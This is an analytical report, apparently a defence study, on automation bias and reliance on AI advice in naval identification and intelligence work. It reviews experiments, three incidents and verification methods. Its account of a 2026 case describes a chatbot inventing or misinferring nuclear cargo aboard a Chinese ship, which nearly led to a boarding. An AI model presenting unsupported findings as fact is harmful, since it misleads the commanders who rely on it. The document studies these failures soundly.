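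In one study, 24 people did a simulated identification task with and without an automated aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how much the aid shifted each person's readiness to call a target hostile. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted that readiness more appropriately than those who were not told. Trust correlated with both what people believed about the aid's reliability and how much they relied on it, but belief and reliance did not correlate with each other. With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a weak link. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an analyst who knows a system's error rate will necessarily act on it.

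### Aircraft identification with AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and several American allies such as Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

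In most test rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. In the statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

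That interpretation is plausible, but switching isn't the same as automation bias, because a change from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as the reverse. The curve is therefore better evidence of how easily AI advice moved people than of how often it misled them. Participants also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested.

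Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%, but the AI was right in many of them. For rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

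Military training may explain some of the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets also got more of the practice rounds right than the public did (77% against 52%), and more of them were men (72% against 43%). The model adjusts for both differences, but it can't adjust for the date of the surveys, because every member of the public answered in 2022 and every cadet in 2025. By 2025, people had had several years of experience with chatbots' confident wrong answers.

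The other headline result needs more care. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's, and conclude that people reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. Their analysis seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the participant and the AI agreed, although they describe it as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the cadets' results cover 516. If so, many cases of "aversion" are cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer.

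The rates for wrong advice have the same problem, because some participants had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and had nothing to change. The share who abandoned a correct answer when the AI contradicted it was therefore probably higher than 8.3% and 18.2%.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the matched public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly affected the cadets. Their attention to testing is encouraging for a watch team, but they were responding only to a claim about testing, and in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one.

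### When people and AI work together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more gain. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI on their own, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

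This last finding indicates under-reliance on balance. When someone reviews an AI's answers and the final result is worse than the AI's own, they have spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. For example, if an AI identifies 90 of 100 contacts correctly, and an analyst reviewing them all corrects 4 wrong answers but spoils 10 right ones, 84 are right in the end. The experiments come from many fields, mostly predate current language models and vary widely, so the average doesn't predict what would happen on a particular watch.

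Language models give reasons with their advice, and these reasons can affect how much people rely on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. When the model explained its answers, participants were more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model linked to sources or when its explanations contradicted themselves.

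Trained professionals have also followed wrong advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them was about 24 percentage points lower.

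However, the comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice. Some of the doctors who did worse may have ignored the bad recommendation and just lacked the help the others had. The experiment shows that even people trained to question advice do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but it doesn't show how often they would have been right without any.

### Mariners

The best evidence from people who work at sea comes from a survey and some simulator exercises. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), researchers in Antwerp surveyed seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. The 66 people who completed the survey looked at images of ships on a collision course, said what they would do, and then saw what an AI "maritime assistant" recommended.

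Respondents mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on whether they could trust it. Trust did not differ significantly by age or experience, or between a simple encounter and a crowded one. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. In their comments, they worried about faulty sensors, jamming and false satellite positions. They also worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves, and one wrote that young officers might "no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own".

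The assistant in the survey was always right, so respondents never had a chance to follow bad advice. Respondents also predicted a weakness mainly in other people. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 100 did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

A simulator exercise at a British university suggests why self-reported trust needs checking against behavior. In a questionnaire, 82.5% of final-year navigation cadets said they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, and 12.5% said strongly. The cadets then worked in small groups to navigate a 393-meter container ship past Land's End in fog. During the run, the exercise staff shifted the ship's satellite-reported position 300 meters east every two minutes.

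The cadets and the younger navigators took eight minutes on average to notice the error, by which time the displayed position was 1.2 kilometers off. Laying the radar image over the electronic chart would have revealed it at once, because the two coastlines would not have matched. Senior navigators noticed almost immediately, and had confirmed the error and told the rest of the bridge within 15 seconds.

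So people who said they had little trust in the instrument still followed it for several minutes. The cadets worked in groups, so one cadet's questionnaire can't be linked to that cadet's behavior. Only a handful of experienced navigators took part. "Slightly" is also vague. Someone who trusts satellite navigation slightly may still see no reason to doubt it on an ordinary passage, and the early errors were small.

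Castro (2022), in *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, tested piloting teams from the Portuguese Navy in a simulator with normal satellite navigation, with false positions and with jamming. The teams that performed best had middling scores for trust in automation. They seemed to differ from the other teams in following the set procedures for responding to a disruption. If that holds more widely, a fleet would learn more by watching whether a team completes its checks than by asking how much it trusts the equipment.

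### Why people accept wrong outputs

Workload is probably the best-supported cause, since it follows from the attention explanation. A person who is tracking a convoy, answering the radio and writing a report has less attention left for a gauge or a second image. Time pressure has a similar effect. In the nine-country experiment, people switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both tighter time limits and aircraft that were harder to see, so the switching could reflect haste, uncertainty or both.

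A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make each remaining error more dangerous.

Analysts can have good reason not to check every answer from a reliable assistant. If an assistant gives 50 answers in a watch and 99% of them are right, spending five minutes checking each one would take more than four hours per watch and find an average of one error every two watches. An analyst who stops checking routine answers may be judging the odds correctly, but it is a mistake to treat high-stakes answers, such as one about a contact ahead of a convoy, as routine too.

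A radar track that jumps about looks doubtful, but a language model's fluent wording can hide differences in quality because the model describes an invented frigate as smoothly as a confirmed one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent and potentially persuasive language adds to the risk of automation bias. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

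*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. An analyst can check "AIS silent for 40 minutes" against the track in seconds, but "Its behavior is consistent with a coordinated attack" offers a reason to agree and almost nothing to check.

A second person does not necessarily catch what the first one misses. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* that two-person crews were about as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce. Each member may assume that the other is watching, or both may watch the aid. On a naval staff, the intelligence analyst and current operations may each assume that the other has checked the track.

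The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Kahn and colleagues add that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An analyst who ignored a boat the system had not flagged may therefore be criticised less than one who raised a false alarm about it, which could discourage analysts guarding a convoy from raising alarms.

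There is less evidence about the effect of rank. In the British simulator, the exercise staff thought that cadets might have trusted the instruments partly because their own instructor had set them up. A junior analyst may likewise hesitate to dispute a label that a senior officer has already briefed to the commander. Over-reliance can also come from the people who set an organization's procedures, not only from bias in its operators. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents with Patriot air-defense missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Errors in the automated identification of aircraft contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

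### Is over-trust the main danger?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues attribute this emphasis partly to the errors AI now makes, which are more often plausible falsehoods than obvious failures.

The argument is roughly that more skepticism would make people safer, because they often accept wrong outputs even when they could know better, these errors are hard to notice afterward, and accepting a wrong output does more damage than rejecting a right one.

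How often people accept wrong outputs depends heavily on the task. Students followed the flight aid's bad recommendations about 65% of the time, while the estimate for West Point cadets was 8.3%. These figures measure different things, but they are too far apart to support a general claim that people usually defer to machines. Errors of omission deserve at least as much concern, and the aircraft experiments did not measure them.

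The claim that accepted errors are hard to notice is more convincing. When an analyst rejects a correct flag, the flag and the rejection are both on record, and someone can review them. An omission may leave no record, and a false answer that the analyst accepts enters a report in the analyst's own words, so the next reader has little reason to question it.

The premise about damage is the weakest, because ignoring a good system can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988. In their account, the crew had rejected a correct output from the ship's combat system. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also suggests that when a system performs better than people do alone, people often make its results worse by overruling it.

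General skepticism makes analysts accept fewer correct outputs as well as fewer wrong ones. The looser detector in the strait, for example, produces 9 correct flags and 40 false ones. If a warning about automation bias lowers the analyst's acceptance of both by ten percentage points, the analyst acts on four fewer false alarms and misses 0.9 more hostile contacts on average. The warning therefore helps only if a miss is less than about 4.4 times as harmful as a false alarm (40 ÷ 9). If a commander chose the looser threshold because a miss seemed more than 18 times as harmful, giving the analyst this warning would work against that choice.

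Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is the greater risk depends on the tool. Most flags for rare attackers are false, and analysts learn this quickly, so under-reliance is probably the greater risk with those flags. An assistant or a track label is right most of the time and rarely gives a warning when it is wrong, which makes over-reliance more likely. The same analyst could easily make both errors on one watch, dismissing the flag on the contact and then believing the assistant's account of a second boat.

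### From the laboratory to the watch floor

The experiments show that people make errors of commission and omission even when they have good information, and naval officers very likely do too. The specific rates measured in the experiments may not apply on a watch, because some differences between the two settings would raise error rates and others would lower them.

Officers know more about ships than students do, and knowledge seems to help, most clearly among the senior navigators in the British simulator. But those navigators had practiced navigation for years, and few people have years of practice at judging a language model's answers. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers, enlisted leaders and other services, because their participants were Army cadets with an average age of about 22.

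The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is hardly long enough for anyone to become complacent. Its AI advice was wrong about half the time, whereas an analyst may see an assistant answer correctly for weeks before it makes a serious mistake. If consistent accuracy increases automation bias, the survey probably understates the bias on long watches with accurate software.

People in an experiment may also suspect a trick more readily than an analyst at the end of an uneventful night who has not been reminded of the threat. In *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents*, 61 certificated seafarers sailed a simulated passage through the Istanbul Strait with false satellite positions. Those briefed on cyber threats did better than those given a routine briefing.

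Analysts on a real watch, however, have options that most of these tasks left out. The aircraft experiments allowed two answers, and participants had to decide within seconds. The analyst can label the contact "unknown", ask for another sensor or tell current operations that the evidence is weak. The analyst can therefore withhold judgment without ignoring a warning, provided that the commander accepts "we don't know yet" as an answer. The commander can't accept that answer for long, because the contact is 20 minutes from the convoy.

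## Three contacts wrongly assessed at sea

Wrong assessments at sea have led US forces to shoot down an airliner, to fire on two of their own jets and, in 2026, to prepare to board a Chinese merchant ship. The first two cases did not involve a language model, but they are worth studying because the crews had to judge a system's output under pressure and the Navy investigated both. Public information about the third comes from journalists.

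### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had just taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian civil and military aircraft shared. The ship's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending toward them to attack.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that uses radar and computers to track many contacts at once and guide missiles toward them. Aegis also kept recordings, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation that summer, could compare the system's measurements with the crew's reports:

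| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The aircraft climbed all the way from takeoff | It was descending toward the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots shortly before the launch | Faster, and increasing |
| Transponder code | One that civil aircraft use | Also one that Iranian F-14s used |

The crew got the altitude wrong even though Aegis had measured it correctly, partly because of how the system displayed it. The large screens in the combat information center didn't show altitude, so an operator had to select the track and read the number from a small panel. The panel didn't show whether the altitude was rising or falling, so to find out, he had to compare two readings.

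The airliner reached about 13,500 feet in seven minutes, an average of roughly 1,900 feet a minute, so two readings taken 20 seconds apart would have differed by about 600 feet. Comparing them is easy on a quiet watch, but the Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats and turning hard at high speed, and Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

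The mistake about the transponder code seems to have been of a different sort. A ship can query an aircraft by radio, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent a Mode III code, but an operator also reported a brief Mode II reply. His equipment received replies from a particular distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He had probably left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. If so, the reply was real but came from another aircraft. A tracker can make a similar mistake by attaching one ship's AIS message to another ship's radar return.

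After the crew heard "F-14", one operator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty concluded that the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". The expectation was understandable. The ship was already fighting Iranian forces, and every captain in the Gulf knew that in May 1987 two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark, which had not fired in its own defense.

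*The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) examines another possible source of the confusion. The Vincennes and the frigate Sides were both tracking the airliner, each under its own track number. When the systems merged the two records, the airliner kept the number from the Sides, and its original number went to a US Navy aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who then asked about the original number would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. This could well explain one wrong answer, but it's harder to see how it explains an operator's repeated reports.

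The crew of the Vincennes also took the airliner's silence as a sign that it was hostile. The ship broadcast several warnings, but some were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the others did not identify the flight clearly enough for its pilots to be sure the warnings were for them. An attacker would probably not have replied either, so the silence was weak evidence of whether the aircraft was hostile.

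The captain of the Sides was watching the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. The aircraft was also inside a civil air corridor, and nobody had detected the radar emissions expected from an attacking fighter. One officer on the Vincennes suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but by then Rogers had heard several reports suggesting otherwise.

Trusting the machine less would not have corrected the altitude error. Fogarty came close to concluding that more trust would have helped, because Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his combat system. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a rejected output, which seems slightly off because there is little sign that anyone saw the correct altitude and decided that Aegis was wrong.

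The Mode II reply complicates this, because it also came from equipment, and a little distrust of it would have helped. The crew needed to give more weight to a continuous radar measurement than to a code that had appeared once, briefly. Trusting or doubting the equipment as a whole would have led them to misjudge one of the two.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed most of Fogarty's findings and called for a better display of altitude. The Navy later paid for research into how software could support decisions in such situations.

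### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On December 22, 2024, the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman took part in its first strike against the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had been attacking ships in the Red Sea for over a year. Other ships in its group then spent several hours defending against cruise missiles and attack drones. During this time, the cruiser Gettysburg mistook several of the Truman's F/A-18F jets for more missiles and fired at two of them. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile struck. The ship stopped the second missile shortly before it would have hit the other jet.

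The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. The Independent's *Stress of Houthi combat was a key factor* reports that the investigators mostly faulted sailors in the cruiser's combat information center, who were poorly trained and relied too much on technology that had been having problems. The article doesn't name the equipment or describe its faults, which limits comparison with the Vincennes.

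A warship has two main electronic ways to tell a friendly jet from a missile. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the system of radio queries and coded replies that misled the crew of the Vincennes. A data link lets ships and aircraft exchange their tracks, so that a jet the carrier has identified also appears as friendly on the cruiser's screen. Faults in either can be hard to see. If an IFF query never reaches a friendly jet, the jet doesn't reply, which is also how a missile would appear. If a data link drops out, a friendly label can disappear or stay at an old position while the radar shows a new, unidentified object.

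Some invented numbers show how much a fault changes the meaning of silence. Suppose a healthy IFF system gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets. A missile is silent every time and a friendly jet only 2% of the time, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of a missile. If a fault reduces the reply rate to 60%, friendly jets are silent 40% of the time and the ratio falls to 2.5. Now suppose that, before the query, the odds are 1 to 4 that an approaching object is a missile:

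- Healthy system: 1/4 × 50 = 12.5, or about a 93% chance of a missile.
- Faulty system: 1/4 × 2.5 = 0.625, or about a 38% chance.

The operator sees no reply in both cases, and only somebody who knows how well the equipment is working that night can tell them apart. The crew also has to know what to do instead of relying on it, which is why the finding about training matters. Sailors who have not practiced identifying aircraft with degraded equipment may act on its output because they have no other method, and warning them to trust it less would not give them one.

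The obvious way to check was to ask the carrier, which had launched the jets and belonged to the same group. But a radio call takes time, and a crew that thinks a cruise missile is coming may have only seconds. It is therefore best to ask before the jets come near. Officers could agree on return routes and times in advance, and tell every watch team when the ship's identification equipment is unreliable.

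It is hard to say whether this was automation bias, because The Independent's account does not make clear what other evidence the crew had. The investigators did conclude that there was over-reliance.

The evidence for fatigue as an explanation comes mostly from another ship, the carrier Truman. The Navy released three more reports at the same time, all on mishaps involving the Truman. The Independent reports that the carrier's captain and navigator were extremely sleep-deprived when it collided with a merchant ship in February 2025, about halfway through an eight-month deployment. The Gettysburg fired in the month the carrier arrived in the region, before the long campaign that later wore down the carrier's crew. Several hours of missile defense can also tire a watch team, but that differs from months without enough sleep, and shorter deployments would do little to prevent it.

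Bradley Martin, a RAND researcher and retired Navy captain, wanted individuals held accountable but also blamed the Navy for asking too much of its crews. He pointed out that the Houthi air threat was far below what China could mount. If he's right, degraded equipment and hurried identification would be much more common in a larger war. Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, said the service had taken "accountability actions" across all four mishaps but gave no details. The sections on discipline are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much of the blame the Navy put on its sailors.

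### The Chinese cargo ship, spring 2026

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on September 18, 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. They wrote that the intelligence report circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The claim was especially alarming because preventing an Iranian bomb was one of Washington's stated reasons for the war.

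The error began with genuine intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this reporting. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence held by the government and came to the wrong conclusion about the material on board.

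The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The format probably did as much damage as the wrong answer, because people would see a chatbot's reply as something to check, but the usual headings made it look as if an analyst had already checked it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, makes a similar point about the familiar format. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to stop the vessel.

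Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the basis of the report. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage.

The check that finally caught the error was available from the start. The analyst could have searched the manifest for an entry that supported the chatbot's conclusion, or asked the command in Hawaii whether its own people read the reporting the same way. The analyst had limited time while the cargo ship was in transit, but far more than Rogers had.

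#### How good is the evidence?

This account rests on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN, and not all four vouched for every detail. The passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attributes the boarding preparations to two of the sources. One of those two and a third source said aircraft were airborne. The two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from one source. The second is an untestable judgment about what China would have done.

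Many outlets repeated the story, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), but they were summarizing CNN, so their articles don't independently confirm it. Some details also changed in the retelling. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* has a headline about "nuclear arms on board", whereas CNN's sources spoke of components. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the claim that this was not an isolated case to one source, while The Maritime Executive attributes a similar claim to CNN's sources in general.

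CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. If the manifest listed industrial equipment that could also have a nuclear use, the chatbot drew an unsupported inference from a real record, and a human analyst might have made the same mistake. If the manifest listed nothing similar, the chatbot invented the finding. Most of the coverage calls the error a "hallucination", which fits the second possibility better, but the public facts are consistent with both.

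CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The reported use of secret signals intelligence suggests a government network, unless the analyst had pasted secret material into a public chatbot, which would be a serious breach. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the two may differ little in accuracy.

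Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions, and no official confirmation, denial or explanation appears to have followed. Their silence is weak evidence about whether the account is accurate, since the Pentagon has reasons not to discuss a secret operation either way.

The published Chinese reaction came from commentators. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Shen Yi of Fudan University called for arrangements between China and the United States to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. He said these would not require either side to share its algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources.

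Tian's advice is sound, but combining sources to reach a conclusion doesn't test the conclusion. The chatbot had already drawn on several sources, which may have made the finished report look stronger. To test the claim that the cargo was nuclear, someone has to look for a source that could show it to be false.

### Three different failures

| Case | Where the error arose | Would less trust in the system have helped? | A check that was available |
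|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | People misread or misreported correct data | Not with the altitude, but yes with the military code | Two altitude readings, or a call to the Sides |
| Gettysburg | A poorly trained crew relied on faulty technology | Probably, if the crew had another way to identify the jets | The carrier's knowledge of its own aircraft |
| Cargo ship | An analyst accepted a chatbot's false answer | Yes | The manifest and the command that reported on it |

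The three cases called for different technical fixes. The Vincennes needed a screen that showed the aircraft's altitude and whether it was rising; more accurate radar would not have helped. On the Gettysburg, repairing whatever was faulty or clearly marking the fault on the display might have prevented the mistake. A more accurate model would have made the error about the cargo ship less likely, but analysts would still have had to catch the model's other errors.

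In at least two of the three cases, people received a claim without being told what it was based on. On the Vincennes, the claim was the spoken word "descending", with no number or time attached. In the cargo case, it was a finished document that didn't make clear that a chatbot had supplied the central finding. Each person who received such a claim could act on it faster than they could test it. It is unclear whether the same thing happened aboard the Gettysburg, because the Navy has not made the relevant details public or the press accounts leave them out.

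Expectation also played a part, since the wrong answer in each case was the one people were prepared for. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranians, the Gettysburg had spent hours under attack, and the report of nuclear components aboard a ship arrived during a war over Iran's nuclear program. A false report that the same ship was carrying stolen cars would have led to a much slower response and probably more questions.

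These cases are a poor guide to how often such errors happen. They are known because someone died, an aircraft was lost or a source talked to a reporter. They also lean toward one kind of mistake, an attack or near-attack on the wrong target. The Stark's crew made the opposite mistake and failed to defend against a real attack. A reader who knew only the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the cargo ship might conclude that crews should always wait longer.

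### Did human review work?

The cargo case can be read as encouraging, because people examined the basis of the report, found the error and stopped the operation before anyone boarded. The Maritime Executive takes roughly this view, calling the episode merely "a misuse of resources" because officials caught the mistake in time. No one was hurt, and just before an armed operation is the right time for a last check. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had no such pause, and a boarding team can turn back, while a missile cannot.

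The other reading is that review failed several times before it succeeded once. The analyst reviewed the chatbot's answer, at least by deciding to send it. The report's recipients could have asked what it was based on before preparing a boarding. By the time someone asked, aircraft were flying and armed teams were getting ready. An accident or a misunderstanding with the Chinese crew might have caused a crisis even without a boarding.

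A final check can also seem more reliable than it is if one sees only the time it worked. Suppose, for illustration, that the check catches nine false reports in ten, and that five false reports reach it in a year. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If an earlier check caught 80% of them first, the chance would fall to about 10%, as long as the two checks didn't miss the same errors. Two reviewers who only read the finished document would very likely miss the same errors.

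Nobody outside the government knows the real numbers, but the volume of AI use is large. TechRadar cites a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million of its people had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. Most of those prompts were presumably routine, and there is no evidence that the analyst used GenAI.mil. Still, even one dangerous false finding per million prompts would mean dozens in those five months.

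Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust it. Their claim about age is an impression, and the experiments with cadets and navigators give it only mixed support. Their claim about pressure is easier to believe. Ynetnews quotes one source as saying "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". If reports reach commanders faster while the checks take as long as before, more of the checking will happen late or not at all.

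The published facts better support the second reading. The encouraging one assumes that the military can count on the late review, but no account explains what prompted it. The review may have been a required step in which an officer must trace the intelligence behind every boarding to its source. In that case, the next false report would probably face the same check, and the main lesson would be to move the step earlier. Or someone may simply have found the claim odd and asked where it came from, and an officer with less curiosity or less time might have let the boarding go ahead.

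## Ways to verify a flag or an answer

Verification means checking an output against evidence that does not depend on it. The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship did this when they went back to the intelligence behind the report. Rereading the report, however carefully, would only have shown them what the chatbot and the analyst had put in it.

### Why a second look has to be independent

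Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If they work independently, the second catches 80% of what the first missed, and only 4% of errors get past both (0.20 × 0.20). If the second just repeats the first one's reasoning, they miss the same errors and up to 20% get through, which is no better than having one reviewer.

Most pairs of reviewers are somewhere in between:

share of errors that pass both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

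Here m is the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and r measures how closely their misses coincide, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With m at 0.2 and r at 0.5, 12% of errors pass both reviewers. Replacing the second reviewer with one who catches only 60% of errors but works independently would reduce this to 8% (0.20 × 0.40). A fleet may therefore gain more by giving the second reviewer a different sensor than by finding a better reviewer to look at the same screen.

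Rereading an answer can reveal a contradiction or a misread number, but it adds no evidence about what is at sea. Asking the same assistant again helps mainly when the second answer differs, since at least one of the two must then be wrong or incomplete. If the answers agree, the analyst has learned little, because the same model used the same records. For example, an assistant that relies on a patrol's mistaken report can repeat the mistake in different words each time.

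The assistant's explanation is also weak evidence for its answer, because the same model generates both and the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. An explanation is still useful if it includes a detail the analyst can look up, such as the time of a report, but the analyst verifies the answer only by looking it up.

Using a different model provides a partial check. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, suggests comparing the outputs of several models and adding human review. This can catch one model's misreading of a document. But if both models read the same patrol report, their agreement is evidence about what the report says, not about which boats were there.

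Following a citation shows only whether the assistant reported a record faithfully. To check whether the record itself is correct, an analyst needs a second sensor, a later report or someone who was there.

### Checking the flagged contact

At 02:10 the contact in the strait is 12 nautical miles from the convoy, and the gap is closing at 36 knots, or 0.6 miles a minute. If the analyst reports it only after a ten-minute check, the contact will be just six miles away when the escorts first hear of it. So the analyst tells current operations about the unverified flag before starting to check it. This watch, including the details below, is invented.

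The analyst checks the track history first. Radar picked up the contact at 02:06, and it has held a steady course since. A fishing boat's AIS track had ended half a mile from that spot at 02:04. A boat making 24 knots covers 0.8 miles in two minutes, so the contact could be the same boat with its transponder off, and the software may have opened a new track because the signal stopped. This is a lead, but an attacker could also have been broadcasting a fishing boat's name.

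Next, the analyst traces the track's two listed sources, the leading escort's radar and a report from the second escort. The second escort received the contact from the leading escort over the data link, so both sources rely on the same radar. The flag is not a third source, because the software generated it from the same track, using a rule about fast contacts that approach without AIS.

The last radar detection is seconds old, but the only satellite image is five hours old. The boat could have been 120 miles away when the image was taken, so the image shows nothing useful about it.

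The analyst then asks for a second sensor. One of the escorts already has a drone in the air. At 02:16, with the contact 8.4 miles from the convoy, the drone's infrared camera shows an open boat about nine meters long with three people aboard and something heaped in the middle. An operator told to look for an attack boat may well see weapons in the heap, just as the crew of the Vincennes reported a descent after hearing "F-14". Asking "What do you see at this position?" keeps the operator's description more independent.

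The image confirms that there is a boat and shows its size, but it can't show what the crew intends, so the analyst asks what would show that the flag is wrong. A fisherman going home would probably hold his course if the convoy turned, whereas an attacker would usually turn to keep closing in. Current operations has the convoy alter course, and the boat holds its course.

Suppose 90% of harmless boats would do that, and 30% of attackers. Harmless boats are then three times as likely to do it as attackers. At the looser threshold, 9 flags in 49 are right, so the odds that a flagged boat is hostile start at 9 to 40. Dividing by 3 lowers them to 3 to 40, or about a 7% chance.

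If missing an attacker is 18 times as harmful as a false alarm, a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 19, or about 5%. A 7% chance is above that threshold, so the escorts still have good reason to hail the boat and keep watching it.

Last, the analyst writes the judgment down where the next person will find it:

> 02:19. Track 3308 is very unlikely to be hostile. Confidence in this judgment is low. The judgment depends on one drone image and one course change, and a turn toward the merchant ships would change it. Software raised the flag, the drone operator described the image, and the analyst assessed it.

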